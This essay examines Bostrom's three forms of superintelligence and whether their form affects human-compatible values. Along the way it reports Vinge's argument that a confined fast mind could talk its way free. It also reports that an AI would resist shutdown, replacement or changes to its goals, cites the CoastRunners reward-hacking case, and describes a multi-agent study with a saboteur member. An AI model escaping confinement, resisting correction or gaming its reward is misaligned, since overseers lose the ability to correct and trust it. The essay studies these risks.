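# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence: Does the Form Affect the Chance of Human-Compatible Values?

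## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Calculators outperform people at arithmetic, and bats are better at interpreting sonar, but neither is a superintelligence because neither can match people in most other domains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence thinks much as people do, but far faster. A collective superintelligence combines a large number of lesser minds. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

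Bostrom drew these distinctions to compare what the forms could do. He holds that they are equivalent "in a practically relevant sense", because any of them could eventually build the others. His argument does not show what goals each form would have, or whether people could live with those goals.

### Intelligence, wisdom and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where an intelligent decision is usually also a sensible one. He means instrumental power, which is skill at working out how to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. He describes wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right, and he thinks a system can have one without the other. His example is an organisation with a very large staff of well-coordinated knowledge workers. It can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but it neglects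 precautions against threats to humanity's survival, grows explosively for a short while and then collapses. Bostrom would still count it as a superintelligence if its problem-solving ability were high enough. He concludes that powerful intelligent systems can be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise".

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills. The later change to this definition matters for any question about values. Under the 2014 usage, a system that gets the biggest questions badly wrong can still be a superintelligence. The earlier definition would arguably have excluded such a system, which would have removed some of the worry about its conduct by definition.

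An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. It wants everything else as a means to them. Someone who saves money for her children's education wants the money as a means and, most likely, her children's welfare as a final goal. Intelligence makes her better at saving. Philosophers dispute whether it also improves her final goals. Bostrom argues, in his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

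### Speed superintelligence and whole brain emulation

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A sped-up mind's subjective time, which is measured in its own steps of thought, passes much faster than calendar time.

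A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The procedure Bostrom sketches might start with a brain preserved after death by vitrification, which turns tissue into a kind of glass. A machine cuts the tissue into thin slices, and electron microscopes scan them, perhaps after staining to bring out structural and chemical properties. Software must then turn the scans into a working model of the brain's computational structure.

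*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion guide to Bostrom's book, gives a range of possibilities for how much detail a faithful copy of a brain would need. It might need only the connections between neurons and some basic neuron models, or it might also need the states of membranes and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. The physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation would require simulating molecules and is therefore infeasible. Bostrom is more hopeful because he thinks it needs mainly incremental improvements in technology and few theoretical breakthroughs. The level of detail could matter for values as well as feasibility. A model that captured someone's reasoning but lost whatever in the brain sustains affection or patience would think fast but would no longer quite be the same person.

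Bostrom's introduction of the speed form differs slightly from his formal definition. He introduces it as an intellect "just like a human mind but faster", which implies human motives as well as human abilities. The definition mentions only abilities, so an AI built from scratch would meet it if it could do everything people can do, but much faster. Bostrom expects most AIs to be extremely alien, and he sees no reason to suppose that a generic AI would feel love, hate or pride unless somebody made a considerable effort to build them in. So we cannot tell whether a speed superintelligence would share human values without knowing how it originated.

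### Collective superintelligence

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Firms, academic communities and countries are weak versions of this, since they solve problems that no member could solve alone. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom rejected the idea that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he treated them as modest examples of collective intelligence, which would have to grow enormously to become superintelligences.

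Bostrom illustrates the scale of improvement needed for collective superintelligence with an imaginary planet called MegaEarth, which has today's communication technology and a million times today's population. He takes Earth's population to be about 7 billion, so MegaEarth has 7,000 trillion people. If at least one in every 10 billion people is a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. That civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence. Ours would not become one through a better format for academic conferences, a 50% rise in world population, or a way of teaching the school day in four hours instead of six.

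Bostrom defines superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. He needs a fixed date because human groups have been getting collectively smarter for a very long time. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and spoken language, writing and printing each increased what people could work out together. By Pleistocene standards, humanity might already be close to superintelligence, so a present-day baseline reserves the term for something still to come. The choice of date matters less for the speed and quality forms because Bostrom compares them with a single human mind, which has presumably changed much less since the Pleistocene than what people can do together.

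MegaEarth is a loosely integrated collective. Its inhabitants remain separate people with separate ends, though together they produce a great deal. Bostrom supposes that they could gradually improve their communication and coordination until the collective became a unified intellect, which might then be a quality superintelligence. The degree of integration seems important for values, because one can still ask each member of a loose collective what they want, and members can refuse, resign or vote, while a fully unified mind may have no separate members to ask. A large group of AI agents with different roles, passing work to one another, would also fit the definition of collective superintelligence if it performed well enough.

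### Quality superintelligence

Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is murky because nobody has experience of a mind above the human range, so he explains it by comparison with less capable minds.

Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them has complex structured language or makes elaborate long-term plans. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have both abilities. The human lead therefore cannot come from computing power or numbers alone, and Bostrom attributes much of it to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in quality of intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

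Bostrom also argues from specific deficits. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though they function normally in most other respects. Some talents seem to depend on specialised circuitry as well as on general intelligence. If so, there may be useful talents that no human has ever had, and whose absence nobody notices. Bostrom thinks a new set of mental modules as valuable as the ones behind complex language would make us superintelligent.

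In his preface, Bostrom notes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the uncomfortable implication is that our fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The analogy seems sound as a point about power, but it is a weaker guide to motives. People have used their greater intelligence both to hunt gorillas and to set up reserves to protect them.

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to this chapter, compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. On this view the collective form differs from the other two, since putting minds together looks like a means of becoming faster or better and not obviously a distinct way of being intelligent. More usefully for the question of values, the guide also points out that Bostrom's forms are ways in which intelligence can be better,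 and that minds can differ in many other respects, such as whether they are emulations or AIs, and whether they are nice or nasty. That seems right. If form and niceness are separate dimensions, any connection between them must depend on something else: how the mind came about, what its parts are, or what pressures act on it once it is running.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's fast dog

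The idea of superintelligence is much older than the three-part division. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

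In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good said computers were likely to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. He still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel", with very many operations going on at once. He did not sort ultraintelligence into kinds.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the contrast between faster and better minds explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's experience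 would yield a single human insight, but allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the strong one was the better guide to what would follow.

Vinge was alarmed even by the weak kind of superintelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or binding them with rules. In reply, Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house with limited access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the masters. He thought rules would fail because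 any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for enhancing people through computers, interfaces and networks, might be a gentler route to superintelligence. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure. He wrote that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition in a deadly light, and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". He spends only a sentence or two on this idea and offers no evidence for it, but it challenges the natural assumption that a superintelligence with human origins would be safer.

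### Values, benevolence and correction

People who ask whether a superintelligence would be friendly may mean any of several things. One is whether it has human-compatible values, meaning final goals whose pursuit leaves people alive, free and able to flourish by their own standards. A mind could have such values without feeling anything for anyone. For example, it might want to prove theorems on a modest stock of computers and have a settled aversion to interfering with people's lives.

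Benevolence is a stronger condition. A benevolent mind cares about the good of others for its own sake and would help them even at some inconvenience to itself. Care that overrode people's own views of how to live would not qualify, because it would already fail the weaker condition.

A separate issue is correction, meaning whether people who discover a mistake can still switch the system off, replace it or change its goals. Good's proviso that the machine be docile concerns correction and places no demand on the machine's deeper motives. A system with dreadful goals could still give way whenever somebody objected, and a kindly one could resist its overseers because it expected its replacement to do less good. Bostrom expects that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or altering its preferences.

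The form might affect values chiefly through inheritance. An emulated person begins with a person's goals, and every member of a human collective has human wants, whereas a quality superintelligence of novel design has no such starting point. Some would expect, however, that a mind that understands more would see better what is worth wanting. Human ancestry is a weaker reason to expect benevolence than to expect human goals, because people care a great deal about some others and very little about the rest. Vinge's worry about evolved aggression applies directly to an emulation. A firm full of decent employees can also follow a policy that hardly any of them would have chosen. A quality superintelligence could use a superb understanding of what people need to exploit them as well as to help them.

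The form of a superintelligence more directly affects whether people can correct it, whatever its origins. A fast mind leaves its overseers little time to respond. A loose collective has many members who might object to a bad plan, but no single place where people could change its goals. A qualitatively smarter mind might propose plans that its overseers could not understand well enough to know whether to stop them. Bostrom allows that the route to superintelligence could greatly affect how much control people keep, even if it makes little difference to what the resulting system can do.

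## What could each form do that the others could not?

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct reach, meaning the problems each can solve without first building a better system. He thinks all three could eventually solve the same problems if they could build other systems first. He doubts that they can be definitively ranked by direct reach, because the ranking would depend on how fast a speed superintelligence is or how much better a quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, he expects a speed superintelligence to excel at long sequences of steps that must happen in order, and a collective superintelligence to excel at work that divides into parts or calls for many different skills. He thinks that "in some vague sense" a quality superintelligence would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the others' direct reach.

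Direct reach affects whether people could catch a system with bad goals before it acted on those goals, but these differences between the forms don't settle what a superintelligence would want.

### Speed and long chains of steps

Each line of a long proof relies on the lines above it, so a faster mathematician would reach the end sooner, but a thousand extra mathematicians would mostly be waiting for earlier lines to be finished.

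At 1,000,000 times human speed, a mind could do eight million hours of thinking in an eight-hour day, equal to a little over 900 years of nonstop thought. A scholar who works 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to work that many hours, so Bostrom's figure of a millennium of work per day is, if anything, low. At 10,000 times human speed, the mind could do 80,000 hours of thinking in the same day, as many as the scholar would work in a 40-year career.

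*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind at the lower of these speeds watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, and the watcher has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate for a fall of one metre, which takes about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter as the fast mind would experience it. The physical world would still seem very slow to such a mind, so Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital objects, or to act through extremely small manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones.

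Even light would seem slow to a mind running at a million times human speed. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which such a mind would experience as 18 or 19 hours. Bostrom concludes that fast minds with a lot to say to one another would do best in computers in the same building. There is therefore a tradeoff between speed and size, because the faster the minds are, the longer the delays between them would seem if they were spread over a planet. Talking to people would seem slower still. If someone paused for five seconds before answering a question, the wait would feel like 58 days to the million-fold mind.

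### Collectives and divisible work

Bostrom's examples of work that suits a collective are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. Different engineers can work on different components, and different staff can run different restaurants. He adds that people must be able to verify the solution to each part independently. If one component fails its inspection, the engineers redo only that component.

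This condition helps anyone who wants to oversee a collective, because an outsider can inspect the parts too. It helps less if the danger lies in how the parts combine, since an inspector could approve every component of a weapon without learning that they were for a weapon.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to networks of computers. It reports that teams tend to do better than a single model on tasks that divide into parallel parts. They can do worse on tasks that are sequential or tightly connected, because messages take time and members make coordination mistakes. One slow member may also hold up the others, and two members may act on conflicting versions of the same information.

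The case for numbers rests on Bostrom's MegaEarth thought experiment. At the rate he assumes, the real Earth has an average of 0.7 geniuses alive at any time, while MegaEarth would have 700,000. He expects new ideas to appear on MegaEarth very quickly.

That expectation assumes that discoveries increase with the number of people able to make them. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz argued that they do not. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals in the fourth century BC, yet they produced Newton and Aristotle. Using four lists of important advances, Goetz estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances roughly flat. He blamed limited attention,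 because scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read the ones that others already cite. On this view, MegaEarth would overlook nearly all its geniuses.

Other participants thought that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems. One had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved making a flake, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment needed large, perfectly clean sheets stacked with layers of another material, and wires in exact positions. The same participant asked whether anyone really believed science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s.

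The flat total is weak evidence that extra scientists add nothing, partly because Goetz's estimates were unpublished when he gave them. If the cause is a shortage of attention, it would hold back a loose collective in particular, and better organisation might fix it. But every form of superintelligence would face the same difficulty if the remaining problems are harder.

### Quality and problems that do not come apart

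Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote largely alone, and he plainly thinks not. He infers that there may be intellectual problems that a superintelligence could solve but that no number of ordinary people could solve together.

He can describe such problems only in general terms. They would have many parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, so nobody could solve one part, check it and move on. They might also need concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use. He suggests that some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough belong here. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, and that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs.

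If that is right about philosophy, it is presumably right about ethics too, and a quality superintelligence might be better than the other forms at working out what is worth wanting. But it would not necessarily want those things. And when a problem is beyond a collective because it has no steps that anyone can check separately, people will also find the answer hard to check.

One participant in the reading group tried to clarify quality by listing past improvements in how people reason, including the number zero, calculus and Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. These examples show how a new concept can help. Before people had a good notation for numbers, they could get more sums done by hiring more clerks. The notation made the sums themselves easy. But the examples are awkward for Bostrom because people with ordinary brains discovered all of these concepts and taught them to others,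 so a collective can apparently raise the quality of its own thinking by accumulating concepts.

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, also questioned Bostrom's evidence from isolated hunter-gatherers. She argued that even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations, so it still belongs to a much larger collective. The comparison between people and other animals is therefore less clear evidence of quality differences than it first appears.

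### How much do speed and numbers gain?

Amdahl's law gives a limit on how much extra workers can speed up a task. If workers can share a fraction p of the task and one of them must do the rest in order, then n workers finish it 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one worker.

If a project would take one person 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be shared, a million workers would finish the shared part in about eight seconds. The rest would still take ten days, so they would finish the whole project just under ten times sooner than one person. Most of that gain comes from the first hundred workers. Ten workers would finish 5.3 times sooner, and a hundred would finish 9.2 times sooner.

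A fast mind avoids this limit because it speeds up the ordered steps as well as the others, but it has to wait for processes it can't speed up. Suppose another project takes 99 days of thought and one day for a culture to grow in a dish. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind does the thinking in about 14 minutes and finishes the project about 99 times faster than a human would. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes about nine seconds, but the total gain is at most a factor of 100 because the culture still takes a day to grow.

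Many important projects involve far more than 1% waiting. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to give people the drug and observe them for many years, at least until it could predict the results some other way. Waiting also gives people a chance to oversee the work, which they wouldn't have if the work were entirely digital. Nobody could supervise the nine seconds of thought as they happened, but someone could inspect the laboratory during the day that followed.

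Both calculations assume a task of fixed size. A million workers who can do little for one project could make good progress on a hundred thousand projects at once, which is closer to what the people of MegaEarth would do. The calculations also assume that the task's structure is fixed, but a better thinker might change it by designing one experiment that settles what would take other researchers ten, or by finding a method whose parts can be worked on in parallel. Quality could therefore loosen limits that speed and numbers leave in place, although experiments would still take some time to run.

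### What the hardware figures show

Bostrom's case that machines could greatly outperform brains relies partly on comparing their components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at no more than 120 metres a second. Optical links between processors carry signals at up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster.

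Signal speed also limits size. Bostrom calculates that a biological brain has to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres if any two parts of it must exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. An electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet and meet this requirement.

These figures are good evidence that biology is far from the physical limits, especially for work that takes many sequential steps. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred consecutive steps, so it must do much of its work in parallel. A machine could do the same things in parallel and also run long sequences quickly.

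But a machine mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because one processor cycle accomplishes much less than a neuron does between two firings. The reading group could not agree on how much of a neuron's internal chemistry contributes to thought. One participant cited estimates of the brain's processing power ranging from 10^15 to 10^19 operations a second, so forecasts of an emulation's speed could differ by a factor of 10,000. He added that supercomputers had already passed the lower estimate, though they were far bigger than brains and used far more power. Bostrom's example from 2013 is the Chinese machine Tianhe-2, which performed about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second and drew 17.6 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for the brain.

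Faster components also don't guarantee better thinking. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind, which might never reach human insight however fast it ran. Bostrom argues that a collective would be easy to enlarge because software is easy to copy, and that copies sharing a goal would avoid many of the disputes that slow down human groups. He also suggests that designers could improve the quality of a machine's thinking by giving it specialised modules for engineering or business strategy, much as people have specialised circuitry for vision.

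He also expects machines to have a larger working memory. People can keep only four or five items in mind, and a mind that could hold many more might immediately see relationships that people have to work out slowly. Grace was less sure of this advantage, since paper already extends our memory to some degree. Another participant suggested that human working memory might be so small because the brain tries out every ordering of the items it holds. Five items have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880, so holding four more items could require about 3,000 times as much computation. This is a conjecture about the brain, but it illustrates why more hardware may not produce a better mind.

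### Are the three forms really distinct?

Grace argued in *Superintelligence 5* that anything a collective can do, a comparable speed superintelligence can do at least as well. A collective needs a task that divides into parts, spends more effort on communication, and has no single member as fast as the speed superintelligence. One person looking up a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people looking it up independently at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would.

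Bostrom would probably reply that a collective can combine many perspectives and skills. One Einstein at 700,000 times human speed would put in as many hours as MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses, but with only one education and one set of blind spots. Grace anticipated this, and answered that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That might work if the mind were good at setting aside its own assumptions, but most people are not, and Bostrom's simplest speed superintelligence is a copy of a person. A collective can also be in many places at once, which matters more for farming or nursing than for mathematics. Grace's argument seems right for pure thought about a single problem, but weaker for tasks that need real disagreement or many workers.

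A different argument would reduce quality to speed. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. Given the right rules and unlimited time, a person could solve any problem that a computer could, even if that computer were a quality superintelligence. Grace asked the reading group whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than a radically faster human.

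The time required is one difficulty. A person carrying out one step per second would need 63 years to reproduce one second of a 2 GHz processor's work. Bostrom claims only that some problems are beyond the other forms for practical purposes, and 63 years is long enough to support that claim for ordinary humans. But a speed superintelligence running a million times faster than a human could do the same work in 33 minutes, so the time required is a much weaker reason to think that it could not match a quality superintelligence. Bostrom partly concedes this when he says that "perhaps" a speed superintelligence could solve some of the problems that defeat a loose collective.

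The better reply is that somebody has to supply the rules. A participant in the discussion imagined giving a very powerful computer to a monkey, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. A person would do better but would still be limited by their ability to think of suitable algorithms. Someone who wrote out the rules for a much smarter mind and followed them by hand would in effect have built a better system, which Bostrom's definition of direct reach excludes. However, the argument does show that people differ from Vinge's dog in one important way, because they can follow written instructions for a kind of thinking they do not understand. We should therefore be careful about assuming that we stand to a quality superintelligence exactly as dogs stand to us.

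Outside pencil-and-paper cases, the line between speed and quality is blurred. One participant observed that making a program 10% faster helps a little with every problem, while a better algorithm can make a hopeless problem easy. Another replied that speed can also improve quality, since a faster researcher can run more trials and make fewer errors. Bostrom writes in a note that the distinction is blurred for AI systems that do not imitate the brain. Since he considers such systems a likely route to superintelligence, the first superintelligence might not belong clearly to either form.

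The remaining dispute is whether firms and states are already superintelligent. Walmart and South Korea can do many things that no individual can. Grace was puzzled that Bostrom compares a collective with today's collectives, when he compares the other forms with a single person. She argued that if we expect something dramatic to happen once an AI passes a certain level of intelligence, we should expect the same once an organisation passes it, and organisations may have passed it long ago.

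Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, and he would probably point to the domains where organisations do badly. A publisher cannot write a great novel by committee, for example. Organisations are also slow. Grace gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a Target shop, where an employee may react at once but the company contributes only procedures it worked out over months or years. Another participant added that Walmart and South Korea are unlikely to improve themselves explosively or become unbeatable, the possibilities that worry Bostrom most. That explains why he pays organisations little attention, but it doesn't answer Grace's question of why superhuman software would improve itself explosively if superhuman organisations have not.

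### Can a team match its best member?

A company can write as good a novel as its best novelist if it leaves her alone to write it. In general, a collective should be able to do whatever its most capable member can do, provided the others recognise her ability and defer to it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested whether teams of language models manage this.

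Each team had four models with no assigned roles. Each model first answered privately. The team then held four rounds of discussion, each in a random speaking order, and the majority of the members' final answers became the team's answer. The researchers told the team which member was the expert in some runs but not in others.

One set of tasks came from research on human groups. In the Moon Survival exercise, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and its error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. Pappu and colleagues gave one member NASA's reasoning and told the others to adopt that member's ranking unless they could justify a specific change. The expert alone had an average error of 14.8, while the team's error was 25.4. When all four members received the expert information, the team's error was only 16.2, which suggests that discussion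 itself did little harm and that most of the added error came from mixing an expert with three non-experts. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that were already old when the study appeared, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

The researchers also gave teams of different and mostly stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the score a team would get if it chose the right answer whenever at least one member had it.

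| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always following a correct member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions, text only) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
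| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by between 6.3% and 41.1%. "Best member" here means whichever model was right on each question, as in the last column, so the loss sounds worse than it is. Their plain-language summary of *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes it more clearly, as accuracy the team could have had by trusting whichever member was right, which no real manager would know. Compared with the best single model, teams that did not know which member was the expert fell short by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by two points or less on four other tests, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

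The abstract also attributes the 41.1% figure to teams that knew who the expert was, but the researchers calculated it from teams that did not. The figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap for teams that did know was about 24%. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but they had considerable help, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert for each question. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests: a team of models can contain more knowledge than any one member and still fail to use much of it.

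The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their experts because non-experts often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more had larger errors. In the survival and election exercises, the gap between team and expert widened as teams grew from two members to four and then eight. Earlier research found that human groups usually match an expert once they know who it is, so the weakness may belong to these models more than to collectives in general. Pappu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained the models to be too agreeable, though they did not compare them with versions without this training.

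When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's performance hardly suffered, perhaps because the others compromised between its advice and their own views, as they had with the expert's. This tendency to compromise could protect a collective from a malicious member, but it could also lead the collective to give too little weight to the objections of the one member who had noticed that a plan would hurt people.

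## Does greater intelligence by itself bring better values?

Bostrom comes closest to this question when he discusses collectives. He expects some readers to object that modern society can't be very intelligent, given the damage it does to the environment and the injustices it tolerates. He replies that a society can become more collectively intelligent without becoming wiser or better off, and he warns against treating every admirable trait as part of a single mental ability.

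His own example, the organisation that neglects threats to human survival and collapses, does not obviously have bad values. Its members presumably didn't want it to collapse, and a firm that cared only about selling hamburgers would have as much reason as a charity to avoid destroying itself. The organisation's mistake seems to be one of judgement, and a more intelligent organisation might be less likely to make it. But better judgement would make a system with harmful goals more dangerous.

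*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a preprint on governing AI systems, uses "wisdom" to mean something closer to values. It describes intelligence as used to pursue a goal, and wisdom as used to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. It rejects the view that wisdom is merely intelligence with more computing power and better data. One of its reasons is that this view would make the orthogonality thesis false, so its argument depends partly on that thesis being true.

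### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as it could. Its intelligence would make it extremely good at pursuing that goal, but would not make it want anything else.

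The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's claim is about intelligence in his narrow sense, not rationality, because some philosophers think a fully rational agent could not have certain goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, but not at all about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday, a preference Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be brilliant at planning either way. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a less misleading word than "intelligence" for what the thesis is about.

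The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Believing that a building is on fire makes you leave only if you want to avoid being burned. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know every truth about ethics without being motivated to act on any of them.

Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or its workings might be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. The first possibility is the easiest to accept, because people often know what they ought to do but want something else more.

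### Possible goals and likely goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence could go with any goal. The thesis would still be true if 99 of every 100 superintelligences that people could realistically build were kind, just as people of any height can play basketball even though professional players are much taller than average. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

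*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously: successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to take precautions, but we need other evidence to estimate the danger.

Bostrom also thinks simple goals are more likely, because it would be easier to build an AI with a goal such as calculating pi than one with human-like values. He seems to assume that designers would have to write the goal in code. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to give it goals this way, and points out that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding. This weakens his claim, though a system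 can understand a goal without adopting it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain more of a numerical reward set by its developers, provides some evidence that in practice a system's abilities don't determine its goals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, and it went in circles collecting them, crashing into obstacles and never finishing the race. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, however pointless, if the reward isn't too rare.

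Winning points in a game is much easier than running a laboratory. Dung leaves open whether developers could use equally varied rewards to train a system that solves a wide range of complicated real-world problems. If only certain rewards would work, a superintelligence's abilities would indirectly limit its goals. He also doubts that the argument applies to all systems trained by other methods, partly because those systems' final goals are harder to identify.

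### Instrumental convergence

A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate pi could calculate more digits if it continued to exist, kept the same goal, became more intelligent, improved its technology and acquired more computers and energy. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that these five aims would help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The superintelligence could have reason to harm people even if it didn't hate them, because they use resources it could use for calculation and might try to switch it off.

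Modest goals are not necessarily safer. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then test the counting equipment, then build better equipment. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would have a reason to continue unless checking had some downside for it or it had a better use for the resources.

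Most importantly for values, an agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, whether those goals are good or terrible. If it expects to want something else next year, it should expect to do less next year for what it wants now. Bostrom recognises exceptions. If other agents could inspect its goals, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they would trade with it. It might also already want to become more compassionate. People, too, sometimes choose to change what they care about, as when someone who isn't fond of children decides to have one and expects to love it.

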